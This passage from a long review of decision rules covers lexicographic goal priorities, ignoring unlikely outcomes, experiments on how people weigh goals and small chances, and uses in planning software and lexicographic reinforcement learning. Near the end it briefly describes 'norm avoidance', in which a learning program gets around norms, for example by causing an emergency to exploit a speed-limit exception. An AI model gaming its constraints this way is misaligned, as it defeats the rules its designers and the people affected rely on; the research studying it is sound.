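With unequal probabilities, the most-likely rule missed the best gamble 38 per cent of the time but still achieved 93 per cent of the possible gain, so most of its mistakes must have been small. The equiprobable rule did well in the conditions Thorngate used, but was little better than choosing at random when the probabilities were unequal and no gamble was dominated. Johnson and Payne concluded that Thorngate had been wrong to play down the importance of probabilities in general.

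Conversely, an approximation can agree with expected utility theory on most choices and still lose a lot of utility. Suppose a walker makes a hundred trips and can save time worth 10 on each by taking a shortcut. The shortcut is safe on 99 trips, but on the remaining trip it leads through the yard with a hundred dogs from the earlier example, where its expected utility is about −624. If she ignores unlikely dangers, she always takes the shortcut, which agrees with expected utility theory 99 per cent of the time. Her total is then 990 − 624 = 366, which is 63 per cent less than the 990 she would get by going the long way round on that one trip.

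The simulations of gambles could hardly have produced such a case, because Johnson and Payne drew payoffs evenly from 0 to 1,000. An outcome with a 1 per cent chance could therefore add at most 10 to a gamble's expected value. Their results support ignoring unlikely outcomes when the stakes are of ordinary size, but provide no evidence about rare disasters.

Ignoring probabilities may do less harm when people have to estimate them from experience. In *The robust beauty of heuristics in choice under uncertainty*, Hertwig, Woike and colleagues (2019) simulated choices in which each rule was applied only to a sample of outcomes. Some rules that ignore probabilities did almost as well as rules that maximise an expected value based on the sample, and sometimes did better.

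### Deciding by the most important attribute

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) designed the simulation in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* to apply also to choices without risk. Every option in a problem had the same set of probabilities, so these can serve as attribute weights. The full calculation multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds the results. The lexicographic rule in effect uses only the most important attribute, because exact ties almost never occur.

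A variant of this rule comes closer to the 1996 model because it treats options as tied if they are within 50 points of the best on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The equal-weights rule considers all the attributes but ignores their importance. Payne and his co-authors applied each rule to 200 problems in every condition, with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. They measured the share of gain as before, and counted mental steps such as reading a value or comparing two numbers.

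| Rule | Similar weights | Unequal weights | Similar weights, none dominated | Unequal weights, none dominated | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 160 |
| Lexicographic | 69% | 90% | 67% | 90% | 60 |
| Lexicographic, small differences tied | 71% | 87% | 64% | 77% | about 79 |
| Equal weights | 89% | 67% | 41% | 27% | 85 |

When weights were unequal, the lexicographic rule achieved 90 per cent of the possible gain with fewer than half the steps. Unlike the other simple rules, it did about as well without dominated options as with them. It did worse when weights were similar, because the lesser attributes together then matter more than the most important one. This fits the condition we derived earlier for agreement, that the deciding goal must outweigh all the lesser ones together.

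Treating small differences as ties reduced the share of gain from 90 to 77 per cent when weights were unequal and no option was dominated. Ties in the 1996 model can be much wider than 50 points in 1,000.

The full calculation loses its advantage when there isn't time to finish it. Payne and colleagues stopped each rule after 50 steps, although the full calculation needs about 400 for eight options with eight attributes. When it ran out of steps, its choice was the best option evaluated so far, and its share of gain fell to between 12 and 28 per cent. The lexicographic rule still achieved between 47 and 60 per cent, because it starts by comparing every option on one attribute.

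### How often lesser attributes matter in real data

Randomly generated problems may not resemble real ones. Şimşek used 51 real data sets from fields such as medicine, economics and sport. The task was to predict which of two objects scored higher on some measure, such as the return on a house. For each data set, Şimşek fitted a weighted sum of the attributes and compared its choices with those of a lexicographic rule that used the same order of importance.

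When the attributes were in yes-or-no form, only 17 per cent of the fitted sums, on average, had non-compensatory weights, which guarantee that the first attribute on which two objects differ gives the same answer as the whole sum. In 32 of the 51 data sets, the share was below 1 per cent. Yet in the median data set, the two answers agreed for 96 per cent of pairs. With the attributes in their original form, many of them numerical, the median agreement was 85 per cent.

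A small example shows how agreement can be so common without non-compensatory weights. Suppose three yes-or-no attributes have weights of 5, 4 and 3. The second and third together outweigh the first, but they reverse the choice based on it only if both favor the other object. If each object has each attribute with probability one half, independently of everything else, that happens in 1 of every 32 pairs, so the rules agree about 97 per cent of the time.

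Many real pairs are also easy to decide. Şimşek looked for pairs in which one object never falls behind as we add up the differences between the two, starting with the most important attribute. In these pairs the lexicographic rule agrees with the weighted sum, whatever the exact weights. For example, if one object is better on the first attribute and the other is better on the second by the same amount, the first object must have the higher weighted sum because its advantage carries more weight. Counting exact ties, the condition held for an average of 87 per cent of pairs with yes-or-no attributes and 58 per cent with the original attributes.

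The weighted sum is only a prediction, so a rule that disagrees with it isn't always wrong. With the original attributes, the sum picked the correct object 79 per cent of the time on average. In the median data set, the lexicographic rule was 96 per cent as accurate as the sum. It was more accurate in some data sets, but about half as accurate in the worst one.

These figures count correct choices and don't measure losses, so choosing a slightly worse house counts the same as choosing a far worse one. The attributes were also known facts about each object, whereas a person who uses the 1996 model compares uncertain prospects.

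## Experiments on how people weigh goals and small chances

Bonet and Geffner offered their model partly as an account of how people make simple decisions. They cite psychological research on the role of reasons in choice, but report no experiments. If the account is right, people's utilities add up across goals, an important goal outweighs any number of minor ones, and unlikely outcomes don't affect what people choose. Researchers have tested each of these claims, usually with other theories in mind. The experiments show how people choose, but not whether they ought to choose that way.

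### Gasoline and ground beef

In a direct test of additive independence, von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, asked 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California to choose between coin-flip gambles. The prizes were real gasoline and ground beef, and participants played some of the gambles afterwards. One pair was:

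- Heads wins 16 gallons of gasoline and 10 pounds of beef, and tails wins nothing.
- Heads wins 10 pounds of beef, and tails wins 16 gallons of gasoline.

Both gambles give a 50 per cent chance of each good, so someone with an additive utility function would be indifferent between them. Participants tended to prefer gambles like the second, in which they were sure to win something. The effect was strong, and it was the same whether participants stated a preference, rated its strength or named a cash value for each gamble.

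Under expected utility theory, this preference implies a negative interaction, as with the apple and the pear in the earlier example. But gasoline and beef are not substitutes. The effect also seemed unrelated to how the two goods interacted when participants valued them without risk, so questions about sure outcomes would not have revealed it.

The measurements also had a problem. Before some of the tests, participants adjusted one gamble until they liked it as much as another. They later tended to prefer the adjusted gamble, whatever else von Winterfeldt added to the pair. No standard theory explains this, and it may mean that the first match was wrong. This doubt applies less to the pair above because that pair depends only on heads and tails being equally likely.

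Earlier experiments had seemed to favor addition. When people judged sure outcomes, weighted sums usually correlated above 0.8 with their overall judgments. But von Winterfeldt cites an argument by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan that a weighted sum will predict even non-additive preferences well, as long as more of each attribute is always better and people's judgments contain some error.

### Health scales that multiply

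Health economists have tested additivity more than anyone else, because they need a single number for the value of a state of health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a scale first developed in Canada, describes health using eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states. Researchers can't ask people about all of them, so they need a formula to calculate the utility of any state from a limited number of answers.

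*Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) derives such a formula for Japan from interviews with 774 people. The interviews used the standard gamble, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility, with the best and worst states of health as the two possible outcomes.

Noto and colleagues worked out the disutility of having one attribute at its worst level and the other seven at their best. On their scale, perfect health has a disutility of 0 and having all eight attributes at their worst has a disutility of 1, so the eight single disutilities would sum to 1 if utility were additive. Each was between 0.46 and 0.63, and they summed to 4.50, far more than 1. The exact figures depend on how the researchers converted ratings into utilities, because respondents rated many states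 on a scale like a thermometer.

They used a multiplicative formula instead. For two problems, with the other attributes at their best, it gives

D(both) = D₁ + D₂ − 0.998 × D₁ × D₂

where D is disutility. The worst level of vision has a disutility of 0.58 and the worst level of hearing 0.46. Together they come to about 0.77. Simple addition would give 1.04, which is worse than having all eight attributes at their worst.

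Good vision and good hearing are therefore complements, like a pair of shoes. For someone who has both problems, curing only the vision problem is worth 0.77 − 0.46 = 0.31 and curing only the hearing problem is worth 0.77 − 0.58 = 0.19. Curing both is worth 0.77, which is 0.27 more than the sum of the separate gains. A person with these utilities would rather face even odds of both problems or neither than have exactly one for certain. Von Winterfeldt found the opposite for gasoline and beef, so no single correction to the additive formula will suit all goals.

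To check the formula, the researchers asked another 263 people to value 53 states directly. Agreement with the formula was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Valuing Health Outcomes* (Feeny, Krahn and colleagues, 2016) reports 0.88 for a similar check in Canada. These checks compare group averages. In a study of hip replacement patients, an older version of the index gave an average utility of 0.66, almost the same as the 0.65 average from the patients' own standard gambles, but the two methods agreed poorly for individual patients.

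Feeny and colleagues list four general health scales and four scales for particular conditions whose developers rejected the additive form in favor of the multiplicative one. All four general scales showed complements. Feeny helped to develop the Health Utilities Index, but evidence also comes from a rival scale, the EQ-5D, which usually has an additive formula. Its developers found the formula fitted much better with extra terms, such as one that applies when any attribute is at its worst level.

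One possible reason for the interactions is that people don't attend to every problem in a description. *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018) reports what 504 Canadian respondents said after valuing states for the index. Half named two attributes that had mattered most, and 21 per cent named three. They were asked whether "one or two" characteristics had been more important, which probably encouraged such answers. Still, if people notice mainly the worst few problems, each further problem will lower their valuation by less than it would alone. Respondents also disagreed about which attributes were most important. Only 49 per cent named pain, the most common answer.

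### Adding up the years of a life

Additivity did better, at least on average, when applied to periods of a life. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, values a life by adding up the utility of health in each period. Bleichrodt and Filko (2008), in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time*, tested this additivity with 57 students in Rotterdam. The students compared lives made up of three 20-year periods, each spent in one of four colour-coded health states: green (the best), yellow, orange or red (the worst).

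In one test, the first option guaranteed orange health for the first 20 years. The second offered green health with probability p and red health otherwise. Under both options, the same chance also determined health in the middle period, which was orange with probability p and red otherwise. The computer varied p until the student was indifferent. The researchers then repeated the test with a middle period that was green with probability p and orange otherwise. Since the middle period has the same prospects under both options each time, anyone who adds up the values of the periods should give the same p in both parts.

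In all three tests of this kind, the median answers in the two parts were very close, but individual students' answers were not. The medians agreed because the students deviated in different directions. Only 4 of the 57 students gave two answers within about 8 percentage points of each other in every test, and 12 did so when Bleichrodt and Filko allowed about 13 points. Some of the differences were probably noise, because when students answered the same question twice, their answers typically differed by 4 to 6 points. But many differences were larger than the method and ordinary imprecision could explain.

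According to Bleichrodt and Filko, the earlier paper *Testing the Additive Independence Assumption in the QALY Model* also found that individuals violated additive independence, but in no consistent direction. Its test was valid only for people who follow expected utility theory, whereas Bleichrodt and Filko's test also works for people who give probabilities too much or too little weight.

The students more often satisfied utility independence, the weaker condition that permits a multiplicative formula. With the 13-point allowance, 35 of the 57 satisfied it in at least three out of four tests. *A Multiplicative Model of the Utility of Survival Duration and Health Quality* reports that most of a group of medical patients also satisfied it.

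Bleichrodt and Filko don't regard violations of additivity as mistakes. A person may reasonably want at least one part of her life to be healthy, and so may care how good and bad periods are combined. Their results support adding up the values of periods when a health service needs an average for many people. For one patient's decision, Bleichrodt and Filko recommend checking the patient's preferences first.

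### Rare and common stamps

Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, tested whether important goals override minor ones. They asked 62 adults to make 33 choices about trading stamps from an imaginary country, Poldevia. Four kinds of stamp were rare and four were common, and participants knew only that rare ones added much more to a collection. Receiving a stamp was a pro and giving one away was a con. The outcomes of each trade were certain, so the experiment tested priorities separately from probabilities.

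The researchers compared the answers with the predictions of eight rules. Three of the rules use only the strongest arguments. Two cancel any argument that applies to both options, then use the strongest that remain. Three count arguments, so that one rare stamp can cancel a different rare stamp. The table shows four of the choices. Its "count by level" column gives the predictions of levelwise tallying, which subtracts cons from pros for the rare stamps and counts the common ones only if the options tie.

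| Option 1 | Option 2 | Strongest arguments only | Cancel shared arguments | Count by level | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare stamp | The same rare stamp and a common one | Tie | Option 2 | Option 2 | 100% chose option 2 |
| A rare stamp | A different rare stamp and a common one | Tie | Tie | Option 2 | 100% chose option 2 |
| Two rare stamps | A third rare stamp and four common ones | Tie | Tie | Option 1 | 83% chose option 1 |
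| A rare stamp | Four common stamps | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 1 | 90% chose option 1 |

Rules that use only the strongest arguments fail in the first row because they ignore the bonus of a common stamp when a rare one is present. Cancelling the shared stamp solves this, but it doesn't help in the second row, where the two rare stamps are different.

Pros can also cancel cons. In another choice, participants could receive one rare stamp and give away four common ones, or receive two rare stamps and give away a different rare one. Both options have a net gain of one rare stamp, so under levelwise tallying the choice depends on the common stamps, and the second option is better because it involves giving none away. 86 per cent of participants chose it. A rule that counts pros and cons separately gives no answer, because the second option has more rare stamps among both its pros and its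 cons.

Levelwise tallying predicted 77 per cent of all answers and was the most accurate of the eight rules for each of the 62 participants. It failed mainly on swaps of one rare stamp for another. The rule counts such a swap as neutral, so it predicts that people will prefer it to giving away a common stamp. Only 38 per cent of participants did, while 45 per cent preferred to give away the common stamp. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people value what they already own more highly, or that strong cons weigh more than strong pros.

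If we treat each stamp as a goal and give all the rare ones the same priority, the 1996 model favors one option in 12 of the 33 choices, and at least 72 per cent of participants chose that option each time. In the other 21 choices, the model favors neither option because each is better on some rare stamp, but a majority of participants still chose the same option in 17 of them. Bonet and Geffner had suggested some form of weighted addition for goals of equal priority, and counting by level is a simple version of it.

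The experiment doesn't show that people give rare stamps strict priority. If a common stamp is worth 1 and a rare one 5, adding up the values gives the same answer as levelwise tallying in all 33 choices, because no choice involves more than four common stamps. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to offer many more common stamps for a rare one. In *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2008) prove more generally that levelwise tallying is a special case of a theory that gives arguments numerical weights.

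Studies of shopping also suggest that many people avoid tradeoffs. *One-reason decision-making* (Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2008) describes a study in which people chose between cameras that differed on seven attributes. 58 per cent relied on one attribute and 33 per cent on two. The paper also quotes a 1989 review of 45 studies, which found that people mostly used rules without tradeoffs. But the same review found that people did make tradeoffs when there were few options and attributes, or once they had narrowed down a longer list. Given these findings, we would expect people to make tradeoffs in the newspaper example, which has only three options and three goals.

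### The priority heuristic

In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a rule without tradeoffs for choices between gambles, which they called the priority heuristic. For two gambles that can only win money, it works as follows:

1. Compare the smallest possible gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher one.
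2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of those smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower one.
3. Otherwise choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The heuristic prioritizes features of a gamble, whereas the 1996 model prioritizes goals. Both treat fairly similar probabilities as equal. The heuristic is meant for difficult choices, in which neither gamble dominates the other or has more than about twice its expected value.

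Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer describe two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between 100 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain 100 million. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and most people prefer the chance of 500 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of 100 million replaced by nothing in both options, so people who choose this way in both cases violate the independence axiom.

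The heuristic predicts both choices. In the first pair, the smallest gains are 100 million and 0, which differ by more than a tenth of 500 million, so the predicted choice is the certain prize. In the second, both smallest gains are 0 and their probabilities differ by only 1 percentage point, so the predicted choice is the gamble with the larger prize.

In the 1996 model, suppose the person's main goal is to win at least 100 million and her lesser goal is to win 500 million. If a 1 per cent chance counts as unlikely and a 10 per cent chance as plausible, both options in the first pair are likely to achieve the main goal. The gamble is then the better choice because it also has a plausible chance of achieving the lesser goal. But most people give up that chance of another 400 million to avoid the 1 per cent chance of nothing. Allais thought this reasonable. Leonard Savage, one of the founders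 of modern expected utility theory, at first made the same choices but later decided that he had made a mistake.

Brandstätter and his co-authors tested the heuristic on 260 problems from earlier experiments. It predicted the majority's choice in 87 per cent of them, compared with about 77 per cent for cumulative prospect theory, the best-known descriptive alternative to expected utility. But a rule can often correctly predict the majority's choice without describing how any one person decides.

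The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued that the heuristic fails when researchers design problems specifically to test it. Consider a choice between these gambles:

- Win $95 with probability p, and otherwise $5.
- Win $55 with probability p, and otherwise $20.

The smallest gains differ by $15, more than a tenth of $95, so under the heuristic the second gamble is better whatever p is. The second gamble also has the higher expected value if p is 0.1 ($23.50 against $14), but the first does if p is 0.9 ($86 against $51.50). In tests of this form, Birnbaum found that people chose the riskier gamble more often as p rose, which means they combined probabilities with prizes. Birnbaum also found that two small improvements in a gamble could together reverse a choice that neither would reverse alone, which shouldn't happen if people decide by a single feature. Few people showed cyclic preferences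 in sets of gambles for which the heuristic implies them.

### Paying to avoid rare losses

Insurance experiments test more directly whether people ignore unlikely outcomes. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey published laboratory experiments in which participants bid for insurance against losses of known probability. When losses were fairly common, average bids were close to the expected loss. When the probability was 1 per cent, bids split between zero and amounts far above the expected loss.

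The people who bid nothing behaved as the 1996 model implies, since it treats a 1 per cent chance as no chance, while the high bidders did the opposite. An average would hide this split. Suppose the possible loss is $40, so the expected loss is 40 cents, and half the participants bid nothing while half bid $2. The average bid of $1 would make people look moderately cautious, although nobody bids close to $1.

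Neither group is necessarily making a serious mistake when the stakes are this small. Someone who never insures against a 1 per cent chance of losing $40 loses an average of 40 cents each time. Ignoring a 1 per cent chance of losing her house may be a serious mistake, because insurance at a fair price would protect her from a loss she can't easily bear. The bids show how people treat small chances in a laboratory, but to judge whether a bid is sensible we also need to know how much the loss would matter to the bidder.

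### Small chances learned from experience

When researchers tell people the probabilities, people on average give small chances too much weight. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a weighting curve as part of cumulative prospect theory. On their curve, a 1 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of about 5.5 per cent in people's choices, and a 10 per cent chance about 19 per cent. Estimates from one setting don't fit other settings well. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer cite research showing that no published set of estimates explains why people buy lottery tickets, buy insurance and make the Allais choices.

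The pattern changes when people have to learn the probabilities for themselves. In 2004 Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave students six choices between gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others saw only two buttons on a screen, which they could press as often as they liked to sample outcomes before making one choice that counted. The table shows two of the six choices.

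| Choice | Took the gamble after a description | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| A 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

After sampling, students were less attracted to the rare gain and less afraid of the rare loss. One reason is that they typically sampled only about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of never seeing a 10 per cent outcome in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so many students had no evidence that the rare outcome existed.

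In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined studies of this kind in a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They confirmed that people choose differently when gambles are described than when they are sampled, and found that the largest cause was small samples. Some difference remained even when people had seen the outcomes about as often as their true probabilities implied. The size of the difference also depended on the problem, and there were signs that people weighted probabilities differently after sampling when one option was safe.

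This only partly supports the idea that people ignore unlikely outcomes. In the 1996 model, a person knows that an outcome is possible, classes it as unlikely and then disregards it. A student who has never seen the outcome is not disregarding it in this sense, and better information might change her choice. The model also sets no numerical boundary for "unlikely", so it is unclear whether a 10 per cent chance qualifies.

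Neither group of students chose badly by the standard of expected value. The 10 per cent chance of winning 32 is worth 3.2 on average, only 0.2 more than the certain 3, and the two losses differ by the same amount. Relying on sampling can be dangerous when rare losses are larger. An option with a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 has an expected loss of 100, yet someone who tries it 50 times has about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the loss.

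## Use in planning software and risk regulation

People may ignore a small chance without noticing. Programmers and regulators have to write such a shortcut down, so we can see which safeguards they add. But their use of a rule is no evidence that it leads to the best choices.

### Why ranks fail over many steps

The 1996 model covers a single choice. To plan many choices in a row, programmers often use a Markov decision process. It lists the states the planner might be in, the actions available in each, what each action costs, and the probabilities of where it leads. A policy prescribes an action for every state. If J(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, then

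J(s) = the minimum over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + α × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, and α is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, starts from any guess at J and repeatedly recalculates it with this formula until it barely changes.

Bonet later worked with Pearl on a version for people who know only rough orders of magnitude. Their 2002 conference paper, *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (Bonet and Pearl 2013, online version), explains why we can't simply put ranks into the formula. The largest term would replace the sum, so adding quantities of the same order would always give a result of that order.

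Suppose our person can reach the newsagent by walking three streets or ten, and each street carries a penalty of 1. Without the discount, the total penalties are 3 and 10, but both routes have rank 0. Walking away from the shop and coming back later also has rank 0. Every state except the goal usually has the same value, so she can't use the ranks to choose which way to turn.

Bonet and Pearl solve this by turning the ranks into polynomials in ε, without giving ε a value, and running ordinary value iteration on them. One polynomial counts as larger than another if it is larger whenever ε is small enough. To check this, they compare the terms with the lowest power first and move to the next power only to break a tie. The routes now have totals of 3 and 10, and the shorter one is better.

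Polynomials can also account for small dangers that add up. In the yard with a hundred dogs, suppose each dog is aggressive with probability ε, a bite costs 1/ε, and the long way round costs 10. With one dog, the expected cost of a bite is ε × 1/ε = 1, so the shortcut is better. With a hundred, it is 100 minus terms that vanish as ε shrinks, so the long way round is better. The minimum rule would treat the two yards alike. But this works only if the user puts the cost of a bite on the same scale as the surprise, as in Pearl's and Wilson's one-step calculations. If a bite costs an ordinary 1,000, a hundred dogs add only about 100,000ε, which is less than 10 for small enough ε, so the shortcut is better.

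The polynomials also contain more information than the user supplied. A rank of 1 could mean a probability of ε, 5ε or ε/2. Bonet and Pearl settle this by giving outcomes of equal rank equal probabilities. In their example, five outcomes have ranks 0, 0, 1, 1 and 5. The first two get a probability of (1 − ε − ε⁵)/2 each, the next two get (ε − ε⁵)/2 each, and the last gets 2ε⁵, so the probabilities add up to 1.

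Treating plausible outcomes as equally likely can determine which option is chosen. If rain and no rain are both plausible, each gets a probability of one half. If getting wet would lower someone's utility by 1 and carrying an umbrella would lower it by 0.4, she should then take the umbrella, because her expected loss without it is 0.5. If the true chance of rain is 30 per cent, that expected loss is only 0.3, and she should leave the umbrella at home.

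Bonet and Pearl prove that value iteration on the polynomials finds the best policy among those that always prescribe the same action in the same state, as long as later outcomes are discounted. They extend the method to planners that can't observe their state directly and must keep a kappa ranking of the states they might be in. Bonet and Pearl report no experiments, so we don't know how much expected utility the convention about equal probabilities loses in practice.

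A rival method uses the pessimistic criterion from possibility theory. Sabbadin (2013), in a 1999 conference paper, applies it to a robot that has to reach one corner of a room. The corner has utility 1, the two squares next to it have 0.5, and the rest have 0. Moves can take the robot to the wrong square, so the program works outwards from the corner, giving each square the highest pessimistic value of any move from it. The values stop changing after four rounds.

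Bonet and Pearl object that values of this kind can't distinguish between decisions. In the robot's final values, for example, staying put ties with the best move everywhere in the room, because the robot keeps the value of its square. To get the robot to the corner, the program has to record which move first gave each square its value. Sabbadin points out that the resulting policies also guarantee a shortest path.

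### Utilities built from goals

Other planning researchers kept goals but assigned them numerical values. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal was true at the end and failed otherwise. Maximising the probability of such a goal also maximises expected utility only if utility has just two values, one for success and one for failure.

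One example is a request for three library books, where two are better than none. One plan is certain to get two of them, and another has an even chance of getting all three or nothing. A planner that maximises the chance of complete success picks the second plan, because the first has no chance of getting all three. If each book is worth 1/3, however, the first plan has the higher expected utility, at 2/3 compared with 1/2.

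In the simplest form of Haddawy and Hanks's model, the utility of a plan is a weighted sum

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + k_r U_r

in which each U measures how fully the plan satisfies one goal, and the last term covers resources such as fuel and money. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one goal the user would give up for another.

A plan can also partly meet a deadline. In one example, a warehouse can receive up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour. A full delivery at any hour from 8 a.m. to noon is worth 0.1. After that the value falls steadily, from 12/156 (about 0.077) at 1 p.m. to 1/156 (about 0.006) at midnight. If "delivered by noon" were a true-or-false goal, a delivery at 1 p.m. would be worth nothing.

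Haddawy and Hanks assume that the main goals are mutually utility independent, which permits either the additive or the multiplicative formula. They treat conditions that are valuable only together, such as having a truck both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., as parts of a single goal, just as one might count a pair of shoes, rather than each shoe, as a goal.

The structure lets a planner save work without ignoring unlikely outcomes. The planner can calculate an upper limit on an unfinished plan's expected utility from upper limits on what the plan can achieve on each goal. If the plan's expected utility can't exceed 0.6 and another plan's is sure to be at least 0.7, the planner can discard the first plan without completing it. Unlike the shortcuts in the 1996 model, this method can't discard the best plan if the limits are correct. However, someone has to supply the weights and the probabilities.

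### Strict order in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Lexicographic methods use a separate reward for each objective and rank the objectives in strict order of priority. A self-driving car, for instance, might prioritize avoiding collisions first, obeying traffic rules second and saving fuel third.

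Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the assumptions behind a lexicographic order. They rely on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions other than continuity can be represented by a list of utilities, compared lexicographically. They add an axiom, "Safety First", under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. In their example, the best policy gives up a high reward to take a safer path, and pursues reward only where both paths are equally safe.

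Exact ties are as rare here as in the robot planning described earlier, and a learning program can compare only estimates. If it estimates that one action is 99.2 per cent safe with a reward of 5, and another is 99.1 per cent safe with a reward of 50, the difference in safety may be noise. Designers therefore usually add a tolerance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), for example, the planner keeps every action whose value on the first objective is within a small margin of the best, then uses the second objective to choose among them. With a margin of half a percentage point, the program would choose the action with the reward of 50.

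The user also has to choose the tolerance. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which uses the same idea in optimisation, calls this the main disadvantage of the lexicographic approach. Small losses can also add up. If a program is allowed to give up 0.1 percentage points of safety at each of 100 steps, its chance of getting through all of them safely can fall by nearly 10 points.

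One way to prevent this is to apply the tolerance to the whole policy. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, define the acceptable policies for the first objective as those for which

(best possible J₁) − J₁(π) ≤ ε₁

where J₁(π) is the total that policy π achieves on that objective and ε₁ is the tolerance. The second objective then narrows down this set in the same way, and so on. This limits the total loss, but in most realistic problems a computer can't work out the set directly.

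Practical methods approximate a strict ranking of objectives, with mixed results. Tercan and Prabhu (*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) report that earlier methods with thresholds had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Their alternative adjusts the policy in small steps, each chosen to protect the more important objectives.

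Qiu and colleagues also work with small steps, but normally set the tolerance to zero. They allow a step only if, to a first approximation, it doesn't make any more important objective worse. They compared their method with Tercan and Prabhu's and with an earlier one by Joar Skalse and co-workers, training each ten times for a million steps per run. The task was to move across a map while staying inside it, avoiding an obstacle, and reaching a goal, in that order of priority. Both older methods scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, which had higher priority. The new method achieved all three objectives. When the map had two goals, swapping their priorities also swapped which one the program scored higher on.

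Ranking the objectives strictly wasn't enough on its own to produce these results. Early in training, a program has explored little of the map and misjudges which steps harm the important objectives. Qiu and colleagues therefore make each update consider only the top few objectives, and choose at random how many. When they removed this safeguard, the program did better on the less important of two goals than on the more important one.

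Other designers set a fixed limit on expected harm. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train programs on recorded data, so that no machine has to make dangerous mistakes while learning. Training first minimises a safety cost, then maximises reward while keeping the expected cost within a budget. They report fewer safety violations and better task performance than rival methods on standard robot and driving tasks.

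Within the budget, safety no longer has priority. If the budget is 10, a policy with a cost of 9 and a reward of 101 ranks above one with a cost of 1 and a reward of 100. The second phase also uses a weighted sum of reward and cost, in which the weight on cost rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when it is below. So the program trades safety against reward during training, at a rate that the budget determines.

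*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows that, for single decisions, a fixed penalty for harm can also enforce strict priority if the lesser rewards have an upper limit. This matches our earlier result that a greater goal overrides lesser ones if its weight exceeds their possible total. According to the same paper, the proofs for Skalse's algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning. A more direct safeguard is to block unsafe actions at run time while the program keeps learning.

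These experiments test whether a program keeps to the order its designers chose, not whether a different balance between the objectives would have served people better.

### Explaining a choice by its goals

Bonet and Geffner wanted people to be able to justify a decision by giving the reasons for it. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) describes a system with the same aim. The system takes a list of options, a table of the goals each option meets, and a ranking of the goals. It first discards any option if another meets all the same goals and more, then uses the ranking to choose among the rest.

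In one example, a traveller needs a room in London. A hotel is clean and near, a student hall is clean and cheap, and the Ritz is only clean. The system rejects the Ritz because each of the others is clean and has a further advantage. If being near matters more than being cheap, the system picks the hotel. Its short explanation is that the hotel is clean and, unlike the hall, near. Its longer explanation is a debate in which an imaginary opponent challenges the choice and a proponent answers each objection.

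Users can also rank combinations of goals. Suppose goals 1 to 5 are in descending order of importance, option A meets goals 2, 4 and 5, and option B meets goals 2 and 3. In the 1996 model, B ranks higher because it meets goal 3 and A does not. In Fan and Toni's system, the user can declare that goals 4 and 5 together matter more than goal 3, and A then ranks higher. The system's explanation lists that pair of goals as the reason.

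Every choice in the system has at least one short explanation, but an accurate explanation can still leave out what matters. The table records only whether an option meets a goal, so a user could enter the two newsagents from the earlier example as equals, even though one is more likely to have the newspaper. Saving the trouble of an umbrella would then be a true reason for choosing the worse shop, but the user wouldn't learn that this choice lowers her chance of getting the newspaper.

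*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines arguments with a learning program. Advisers inside the software represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm, such as a ban on speeding, applies in the current situation. The program then selects actions lexicographically, with a tolerance. Alcaraz identifies a new problem, norm avoidance, where a program learns to get around norms. For example, if a speed limit has an exception for emergencies, the program might gain by causing an emergency. Putting compliance first does not prevent this, because the program breaks no norm.

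### A regulator's cut-off

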